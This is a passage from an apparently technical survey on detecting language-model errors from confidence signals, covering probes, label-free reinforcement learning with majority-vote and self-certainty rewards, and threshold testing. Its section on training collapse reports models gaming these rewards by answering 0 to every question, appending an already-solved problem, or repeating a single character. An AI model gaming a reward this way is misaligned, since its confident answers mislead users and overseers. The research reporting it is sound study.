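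Averages like these can hide large differences between kinds of error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated errors into those that come from a strong association with the subject and those that don't. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", for example, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". For an obscure person, it may name a city with no particular connection to them.

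To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the connections through which the subject's name influences the answer, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 8,787 errors on 12,293 prompts, and 1,406 of them were associated. The probability of the answer distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.86, but from associated errors with an AUROC of 0.49, which is chance level. The figures for a Mistral model were 0.89 and 0.46.

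The sorting method may explain part of this contrast. Blocking the subject's name can change a peaked distribution more than a flat one, so the test may have selected peaked errors directly. Even so, these errors made up about 16% of Llama's total, and a threshold on the answer's probability would have missed most of them.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which come from a peaked distribution, therefore made up a growing share of all errors as models improved.

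The table shows how well four signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing its output) whether an answer is correct.

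| Signal | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy nearly follows from the definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can have lower entropy. The drops in the other three rows are more informative, because those signals don't depend on comparing samples.

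Step-by-step reasoning can make errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, drawing eight answers per problem, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For example, if four wrong answers are "12" and a fifth is "15", six of the ten pairs match, which gives 0.6. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the smaller model averaged 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51 with it. The average rose with reasoning in all ten combinations of model and dataset.

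Reasoning also cut the proportion of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A user would therefore see fewer mistakes, but would be less likely to catch the remaining ones by checking whether samples agree.

### When the input leaves something out

Contracts and technical manuals often give familiar words special meanings. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives an example of a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause concludes that the distributor must also report use of a similar name that isn't on the list. Systems that show a model selected passages can easily cause this mistake. In one of the paper's experiments with contracts, only 29–44% of the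 retrieved sets of passages included the relevant definition.

For a controlled test, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about made-up vocabularies and withheld the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words with their usual meaning. Redefined words cause more errors than invented ones because they already have a plausible meaning.

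The model also gave ten sampled answers to each of 761 questions. Its initial answer was wrong on 229 of these, and on 93 of those, all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer. The table shows how well three signals detected errors on a subset of 456 questions.

| Signal | AUROC, all words | AUROC, redefined common words |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.616 | 0.557 |
| Entropy of the votes | 0.616 | 0.557 |
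| Stated confidence | 0.617 | 0.463 |

The test most similar to using a top share predicted the errors of two larger models from the option probabilities of a smaller one, Qwen2.5 7B. On redefined words, the AUROC was 0.54 for one larger model and 0.52 for the other. Mistakes in the answer keys, which a model drafted, would also have lowered all these figures. In a check of 20 questions of each kind, two models both agreed with the key on 18 of the made-up vocabulary questions but only 13 of the contract questions.

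Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model instead had to explain the word from its own knowledge, accuracy reached only 71%, because the explanations corrected 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones. The model evidently lacked the information, so a better confidence formula could at most have indicated that something was missing.

A second model is of limited use for detecting this kind of error. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for a large Llama model, and adding a probe on a second model raised the AUROC in the last row of their table from 0.79 to 0.87. But of the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong when definitions were missing, DeepSeek also got 78% wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. The 78% includes questions that the two models got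 wrong in different ways, so it isn't directly comparable with the 9.6%. Still, models that have learned the same usual meaning will tend to fail on the same redefined words.

In the navigation study described earlier, the missing information was often visual, such as a landmark just outside the camera's view. Wang and colleagues found that both the margin and the entropy over all actions were similar on the failed stretches and on the expert's route. However, they started each failed stretch where the path had clearly diverged from the expert's, possibly after the agent had made the wrong decision. An agent already in the wrong corridor may have an easy choice of next step. Averaging over a stretch could also hide one doubtful decision among several easy ones.

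Wang and colleagues then trained one of the three agents to look left, ahead and right before some of its moves. On 100 test routes, it reached the goal 73% of the time when it was free to choose when to look, and it looked at about 30% of decisions. Success fell to 62% when it had to look at every second decision and to 52% when it could never look. The agent did better by choosing when to look than by looking more often on a fixed schedule, so it must have learned some clue to when it needed more information, even though the original agent's margin had not provided one.

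### What probes can find inside the model

A model's activations may contain information about its errors that its output probabilities don't show. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to elicit popular misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. The table shows the AUROC for four of the models.

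| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

This advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. With Qwen2 7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three other datasets. A simple internal method, which checks whether an answer's activations are closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones, scored 0.91 to 0.97.

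These results are consistent with the example of the two towns. A popular misconception usually appears in the training text alongside corrections, so the model can learn that the claim is disputed. The labels also give the probe outside information about which answers are true. The researchers gave the models ready-made answers instead of testing the models' own outputs, so the high AUROCs may not carry over to detecting a model's own mistakes.

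Cheang and colleagues used the models' own answers, and their probes were much weaker on errors that resemble real recall ("associated" errors). For Llama, three kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated ones. The researchers also trained the model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new unassociated cases, but after training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new associated cases.

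Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing the town example. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified an implanted false fact as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, combined these with 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 to classify the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events. The probes may have succeeded by detecting quirks of the generated documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

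A probe that detects an error in a model's working may not predict whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for example by adding one or multiplying it by ten. Across five set-ups with Qwen and Llama models, probes distinguished altered from unaltered problems with AUROCs of at least 0.98, but predicted whether the alteration would make the final answer wrong with AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.53.

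The output probabilities were poor at both detecting the alteration and predicting a wrong final answer. In the detailed results for three of the set-ups, the average gap between the two most probable tokens had an AUROC of 0.43 to 0.65 for detection and 0.50 to 0.62 for prediction.

The figures for predicting wrong answers are rough. The models without a reasoning mode solved only 23–31% of the unaltered problems, so there were few right answers that an alteration could make wrong. Goel and colleagues also trained the probes to detect alterations, and probes trained on failed answers might predict failure better. The gap still matters to an engineer rejecting wrong outputs, because a probe that flags nearly every altered problem doesn't show which answers to reject.

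### How well probes transfer to new datasets

A probe can learn features of a dataset instead of general signs of correctness. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone and tested it on three other question sets, its average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets and testing on another worked much better for models with at least a billion parameters.

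| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Unlike the larger models, the GPT-2 models had not been instruction-tuned, so either size or tuning could explain why they gained so little. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance, at 0.18 to 0.47, on another dataset with a different format, although probes trained on that dataset reached 0.99. Activations for correct and incorrect answers in that dataset therefore differed, but not in the way the TruthfulQA probes had learned.

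Probes transfer better between similar tasks. For self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on trivia and tested on science questions, or vice versa.

Kazei also found large differences between models. For Llama 3.2 3B, a probe tested on a new factual dataset kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the advantage collapsed. Kazei tested whether a classifier could predict correctness using only features of the question, such as its wording, subject and expected difficulty. On the 784 questions, the Qwen3 probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best such classifier, a difference within the noise. An apparently good probe may therefore have learned mostly which questions are hard, which an engineer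 could find out without the model's activations.

### Errors that a peaked list is likely to miss

A wrong answer is most likely to come with a peaked list when it would be right if the model's information were correct and complete. For example, the model may repeat a mistake found in most sources, give a fact that has changed since training, use the usual meaning of a word that a document redefines, or calculate correctly from a wrong earlier figure. The list can also be peaked when the model gives a strong association instead of the fact in question, as with Obama and Chicago. Looking for more candidates is unlikely to help in these cases, because the model's probability is already concentrated on the wrong answer. Candidate scores are better for detecting errors on subjects about which the model has little information, because it tends to spread its probability over many guesses.

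How often each kind of error occurs depends on what people ask. Cheang and colleagues grouped their prompts by how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. For the least viewed subjects, Llama's answers were unassociated errors 94% of the time and associated errors 1% of the time. For the most viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%, so about 29% of the errors were associated errors, which answer probability failed to detect. An engineer who tests a threshold mainly on obscure subjects will therefore overestimate the share of errors it catches on well-known ones.

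## What happens when models are rewarded for being peaked

Training on verifiable rewards, described earlier, usually needs an answer key, which is expensive to produce and doesn't exist for many questions. Agreement among sampled answers, or certainty about the next token, could replace the key if it is a sign of correctness. Several research groups have trained models using these measures as the reward. Accuracy often rises at first, sometimes by as much as with an answer key, but the training also raises the confidence score whether or not the answers improve.

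### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), train a model on test questions without using the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The program updates the model on 32 of the responses, and the updated model writes the responses for the next round.

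The update uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response against the others for the same question. The score is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 20 of 32 responses match the majority answer, those 20 score 0.77 and the other 12 score −1.29. The update makes responses with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If all 32 match, every score is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

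### Rewarding certainty about the next token

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the vote with self-certainty, the measure described earlier of how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. The model writes seven responses to each question, and GRPO scores each response by comparing its self-certainty with the others'. With only three responses, self-certainties of 12, 14 and 16 would give scores of −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Adding 5 to all three self-certainties would leave the scores unchanged, so a response is rewarded only for having higher self-certainty than the model's other responses to the same question. A penalty also keeps the model close to its starting point.

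Intuitor doesn't need to extract or compare final answers, so unlike voting it also works for code.

### How a majority reward empties the top share

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With enough samples, A wins the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if training fully optimised this reward while a penalty held the model near its current state, it would multiply A's probability by a constant factor f and rescale:

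new P(A) = f × P(A) / [f × P(A) + 1 − P(A)]

The factor is greater than 1 and depends on the strength of the penalty. The table uses f = 2.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |

This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If A is right, the model now gives the right answer almost every time instead of half the time, but if B is right, it almost never does. Real training moves the model only part of the way in each step, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1, provided that the same answer keeps getting the most votes and each step makes it more probable.

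Suppose the model was calibrated at the start, with a top share of 0.8 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. After ten rounds the shares are 0.9998 and 0.999, but the top answers are still right only 80% and 50% of the time. The log-odds still differ by 1.39, so in this idealised case an exact score could still rank the easy questions above the hard ones. A vote over 64 samples would nearly always be unanimous for both kinds of question. GRPO would also narrow the gap in log-odds, because it stops updating on a question once all the samples agree, while shares on the hard questions continue to rise.

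Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a majority vote can be wrong: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or the sample may happen to favour a different answer. Taking more samples reduces only the second kind of error. With two possible answers, if the right one has a probability of 0.6, a vote of 15 samples is wrong 21% of the time and a vote of 63 about 5% of the time. If the right one has a probability of 0.4, the vote of 15 is wrong 79% of the time and the vote of 63 about 95% of the time.

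### How much accuracy the rewards have added

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each set of test questions. The table shows the percentage of single responses that were correct before and after training. The first three sets contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
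| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics are large, although the models were trained on the same questions used to test them. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of questions also improved its results on the others, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

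In the three-answer example, training can raise the accuracy of single responses only to that of the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues found that trained models exceeded that accuracy. Something learned on one question must therefore have helped with others, an effect the example leaves out.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three kinds of reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

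| Training reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, rewarding the most common answer worked about as well as rewarding answers that matched the answer key. Rewarding self-certainty did slightly worse in mathematics but better on code. Some gains from this kind of training come from the model learning to respond properly. Intuitor raised a smaller Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%, but before training the model had mostly produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat prompts.

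*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects six comparisons from two other papers, including the one by Zhao and colleagues. In these comparisons, rewarding the most common answer gave 55% to 100% of the gain from rewarding answers that matched an answer key.

### How the training collapses

A model can raise its self-certainty just by making unlikely tokens even less likely, which doesn't improve its answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this by maximising self-certainty directly instead of using it to compare responses, as Intuitor does. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Intuitor remained stable in the same test, probably because it only makes some of the model's own responses more or less probable.

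The result also depends on which model computes the score. When a frozen copy of the starting model computed it, the trained model began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates. This raised the measured certainty, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model was updated along with the trained model.

Other certainty rewards failed in ways that match their length biases. Rewarding the summed log-probability made responses shorter and shorter, while rewarding the average log-probability per token made them too long. Rewarding low token entropy made a small model repeat a single character whatever the prompt.

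In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority rewards. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. At update 846, it was given one problem about preparing a sugar solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel. Its working contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but its final answer to both was 0. All its responses agreed, so they earned the full reward.

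This goes beyond the three-answer example, where the original favourite wins. Answering 0 to every question is an easy way to make all the samples agree, and training on one question makes the same answer more likely on the next. A top share calculated from these final answers would be 1 on both problems.

In the same study, majority rewards produced lasting improvement only in models specialised in mathematics, and self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting. This collapse conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' stable runs, though training length may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues' two-epoch comparison would have taken about 120 updates at their usual batch size, while one of Rahman and colleagues' models collapsed under self-certainty only after about 200.

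He et al. studied longer training more systematically, using a small Qwen3 model and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority rewards at first worked as well as or better than rewards based on an answer key, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned the settings for five kinds of majority and certainty reward, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 updates.

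### Why fewer training problems can be safer

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of distinct problems. He et al. gave every run 600 updates of 32 problems each, but drew those problems from sets of different sizes. Runs with 32 or 128 distinct problems remained stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the runs with 32 and 512 problems under three random seeds gave the same result.

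Training on a small set of problems may change the model's behaviour on those problems without changing it much elsewhere. After 600 updates, the 32-problem run had moved only about half as far from the starting model as the 512-problem run, measured by KL divergence. A small set may also stop providing a training signal, since relative rewards vanish once all the samples agree.

In an extreme test, the model was trained on 32 problems for which its most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 updates, the votes were converging but every majority answer was wrong, so strong agreement on these problems had become a sign of a wrong answer. Accuracy on two other sets of competition problems still improved.

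Increasing the number of responses per problem to 32 made collapse happen sooner. This fits the earlier calculation, because a vote over more responses identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably, even when that answer is wrong.

### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

A model can learn from votes that are often wrong because, as Wilson and colleagues point out, each update combines the effects of many questions. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, they found that a question contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and it matters more whether the errors from different questions add up.

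Suppose each question pushes the model one unit in a helpful direction, and half the questions also have a wrong label that pushes it five units in some other direction. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their effects partly cancel, and their combined push grows only with the square root of the number of wrong labels.

| Questions in the update | Helpful push | Total error, unrelated directions | Total error, same direction |
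|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 256 | 256 | 57 | 640 |

With a batch of 256 questions, unrelated errors turn the update by only about 13 degrees. Errors that all push in the same direction outweigh the helpful part of the update by 2.5 to 1, regardless of batch size.

Wilson and colleagues checked which case applies by calculating the updates that majority votes and answer keys would produce from the same responses. They compared the updates' directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five Qwen and Llama models.

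They then deliberately flipped some of the answer-key labels and found that the pattern of errors mattered far more than their number. Flipping about 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same fraction by a shared rule, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, reduced it to 0.29. When the shared rule flipped 31%, the cosine fell to −0.13, meaning the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

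Intuitor rewards confident responses on every question, so its errors are more likely to share a direction. With response length held constant, its cosine was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models but 0.76 to 0.79 for the two Llama models.

This also explains how training can beat the original majority vote. Wilson and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with majority rewards and tested it on 134 hard problems it had not trained on. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 updates, it was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), whereas drawing new samples alone corrected about 7% of wrong majorities. Only three problems went from right to wrong.

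Even so, matching updates didn't lead to equally good models. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with an answer key. Single-response accuracy rose by similar amounts, 24 percentage points with majority rewards and 26 with the answer key. Majority rewards therefore mostly made single responses agree with the vote, while the answer key also made the vote more accurate. Errors built up across updates slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs lasted only 26 updates, far too few to rule out the later collapses that He and colleagues saw.

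### When to expect gains and when to expect collapse

Majority rewards should work best when a model already knows the subject fairly well, its errors differ from question to question, and each update covers many varied questions. Wilson and colleagues expect them to fail on widely shared misconceptions, where many wrong labels push the model in the same direction. They also expect trouble when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. A run by He and colleagues on 32 wrongly answered problems supports this for the training problems, but accuracy on other problems improved.

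Labels should also come from the current model. Wilson and colleagues tried labels from a frozen starting model. These were almost as accurate as the current model's labels (33% correct compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the helpful part of the update, compared with 98% for the current model's labels.

How much a model learns from majority rewards can depend on its earlier training. Rahman and colleagues found that a small Llama model learned little until they had trained it on worked examples with explicit reasoning. Additional training on mathematical text increased the gain, but didn't help much if the worked examples left out the reasoning.

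He and colleagues propose using a short majority-reward run to judge a model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training with an answer key. They define collapse as the point where the reward's accuracy falls below 1%. Measuring that accuracy requires correct answers, although they say the test needs none.

Some researchers change the reward instead. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when it meets a strict standard of agreement, and uses negative labels to rule out some answers. This standard removes answers with weak agreement but keeps mistakes the model makes confidently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from outside the model by checking answers with tools, which can keep a popular wrong answer from being rewarded. This matters most on hard problems, where correct solutions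 are often in the minority (Wu, Tan and colleagues, *Beyond Majority Voting*).

### Why the confidence score needs a new test

A rising reward can't show that a confidence score still works, because training raises the reward directly. In Wilson and colleagues' majority-reward run, the average share of responses matching the majority exceeded accuracy by 9 percentage points at first and by 15 later. When the reward came from an answer key instead, this gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

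Even training with an answer key can make a threshold chosen beforehand unsafe. In that run, the majority answer's average share rose from 0.38 to 0.55 over 26 updates, while the fraction of majority answers that were correct rose only from 34% to 37%. After training, a threshold of 0.5 would probably have accepted many more answers than before, and a larger fraction of them would have been wrong.

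The score can remain useful after this kind of training. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated a model's right and wrong answers on MATH-500 better after Intuitor training than after training with an answer key. Average self-certainty also rose, so an engineer would need to set a new threshold.

An engineer therefore has to measure calibration and discrimination again on labelled outputs from the trained model, including its answers to questions it wasn't trained on. Comparing the model's final answers across unrelated questions is an easy extra check that needs no labels. It would have caught the failure of the model that always answered 0, even though that model's samples agreed perfectly.

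## Testing the signal and acting on it

To test whether the top share or the margin works for a particular system, an engineer needs a set of its outputs marked right or wrong. Sorting these by confidence gives a risk–coverage curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the fraction of inputs that the system answers and selective risk as the error rate among those answers.

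### A curve from ten cases

Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes ten clips, and a listener marks six of the transcripts as correct. The table sorts the transcripts by top share. The last two columns of each row show what happens if the system accepts that transcript and all those above it.

| Top share | Margin | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | yes | 10% | 0% |
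| 0.95 | 0.92 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 0.86 | no | 30% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | yes | 40% | 25% |
| 0.84 | 0.80 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 0.77 | 0.69 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | 0.41 | no | 70% | 29% |
| 0.62 | 0.52 | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 0.13 | no | 90% | 33% |
| 0.41 | 0.05 | no | 100% | 40% |

Accepting every transcript gives an error rate of 40%. With a threshold of 0.75, the system accepts six transcripts, one of them wrong, and the error rate falls to 17%. If the top share carried no information, the error rate would stay near 40% at every threshold. A stricter threshold isn't always safer, though. At 0.92, the system accepts only three transcripts, including a wrong one with a top share of 0.93, so the error rate rises to 33%.

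The margin ranks the correct transcript with a top share of 0.90 above the wrong one with 0.93, and the correct one with 0.62 above the wrong one with 0.70. A margin threshold of 0.50 accepts seven transcripts, one of which is wrong (14%). The AUROC is 0.88 for the margin and 0.79 for the top share.

Researchers often summarise the curve by averaging the selective risk over all levels of coverage, which gives 0.22 for the top share and 0.17 for the margin. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that confident mistakes have too much influence on this average. In the example, the swap near the top of the list changes it by 0.033 and the lower swap by 0.014, although each exchanges one right and one wrong transcript. The paper proposes dividing the accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the accepted ones. The area under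 the new curve depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

area = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

This gives 0.13 for the top share and 0.11 for the margin, and both swaps now count equally. The older average may still be more useful for a system that will answer only the few inputs it is most confident about.

The margin's lead here depends on just two pairs of transcripts, so it could easily be chance. The engineer can check this by redrawing the labelled cases many times at random with replacement, recomputing both AUROCs each time and counting how often the margin's is higher. The choice of score hardly mattered in a larger test, reported by Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They used 1,172 multiple-choice science questions and set thresholds meant to keep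 the error rate among answers below 10%. The small model Qwen3-4B could answer 84.9% of the questions with the top share, 84.1% with the margin and 85.0% with token entropy.

### Choosing a threshold

The engineer should choose a threshold on one set of labelled cases and measure the error rate on another, to avoid the optimistic bias in SAGE's 96% figure.

Even then, a small set gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If one of six accepted transcripts is wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard upper limit for an error rate, is 58% at 95% confidence. If the true error rate were higher, one or fewer errors in six would occur less than 5% of the time.

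To show with 95% confidence that the error rate at a fixed threshold is at most 10%, an engineer needs 29 accepted cases with no errors, 46 with one error, or 200 with no more than 12. A limit of 1% requires 299 accepted cases with no errors. Rejected cases don't count, so if a system answers 30% of its inputs, the engineer needs about 100 labelled inputs to get 29 accepted ones.

### When the labels are wrong

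Marking outputs by hand is slow, so researchers usually label them automatically. Some methods count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and others use a language model to judge whether the two agree, but both kinds mislabel some answers.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, work out the effect of random mistakes. If the program flips each label with probability p,

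measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If half of the outputs are correct and 10% of the correctness labels are flipped at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. If 90% of the outputs are correct, the same 10% of flips means that half of the outputs labelled wrong are actually correct, and the AUROC falls to 0.65. Random labelling mistakes pull every confidence score's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so with enough data they don't change which score comes out best.

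Labelling mistakes that depend on the length of the output are more harmful, because many confidence scores also depend on length. Suppose short and long answers are equally common and equally often right, but a word-overlap rule marks 80% of the short ones and only 40% of the long ones as correct. A score that only ranks short answers above long ones then has an AUROC of 0.71, although it contains no information about correctness.

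Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found this effect in practice in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They tested eight confidence methods on four models and four question-answering datasets, using seven ways of labelling answers, and the ranking of the methods changed with the labels. Answer length alone was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. The positions of sequence probability and average token probability also shifted a lot. They suggest that length bias may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in the LM-Polygraph benchmark.

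To check which labels could be trusted, four people marked each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed with people best. One common word-overlap measure was so biased towards short answers that no single cut-off worked across tasks. However, a language-model judge can also be biased, especially if the same model produces the confidence score.

Researchers can make a method look better than it is through their choice of labels, even unintentionally. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each method ranked in the top three across question-answering tests, first with results averaged over several judges and then with the labels that favoured that method most.

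| Confidence score | Top three, several judges | Top three, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the greedy output | 38% | 69% |
| Average token log-probability | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy, averaged by length | 56% | 67% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

One recommendation is to compute the AUROC separately for several judges and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04, as large as many published differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. For code, unit tests avoid the problem. Judges did badly on a task where the model had to write text that met fixed rules, because a valid answer can look nothing like the reference.

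Even with perfect labels, a score with a high AUROC can be poorly calibrated. In tests by Hobelsberger and colleagues, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.841 on trivia questions but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.147. Comparing average confidence (65%) with accuracy (61%) wouldn't have revealed the problem, because confidence was too high for some answers and too low for others. Poor calibration matters when a threshold is calculated from the penalty for an error, as in Chow's rule, but not when it is chosen from labelled cases.

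### Training a small model to correct the confidence

An engineer with labelled outputs can also combine several measures instead of picking one. A simple way is logistic regression, which finds the weights a, b and c that best predict correctness:

confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a + b × gap + c × log of list mass))]

Here the gap is the difference between the two best log-probabilities. With made-up weights of −0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the three-transcript example, which has a gap of 2.3 and a list mass of 0.348, gets a confidence of 0.69. If every score were lower by 10, the gap and the top share would stay the same, but the confidence would fall to 0.01. The regression can therefore use the information that normalising removes, if labelled outputs show that it helps.

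Jia and Van hamme correct the confidence of single tokens in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, the speech study mentioned earlier. Their module takes eight numbers: a token's score and rank, the summed scores before and after it, and the four highest scores at that step. It has one hidden layer of 64 units and only about 600 parameters, and it outputs a confidence between 0 and 1.

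To train the module, the researchers ran a speech recogniser on audiobook recordings, aligned its output with the true transcripts and labelled each token as right or wrong. They then compared the module's confidence with the recogniser's ordinary softmax probability for each token. Besides the ECE, they report the maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin.

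| Test speech | Source of confidence | ECE | MCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | Token softmax | 1.75% | 20.04% | 0.919 |
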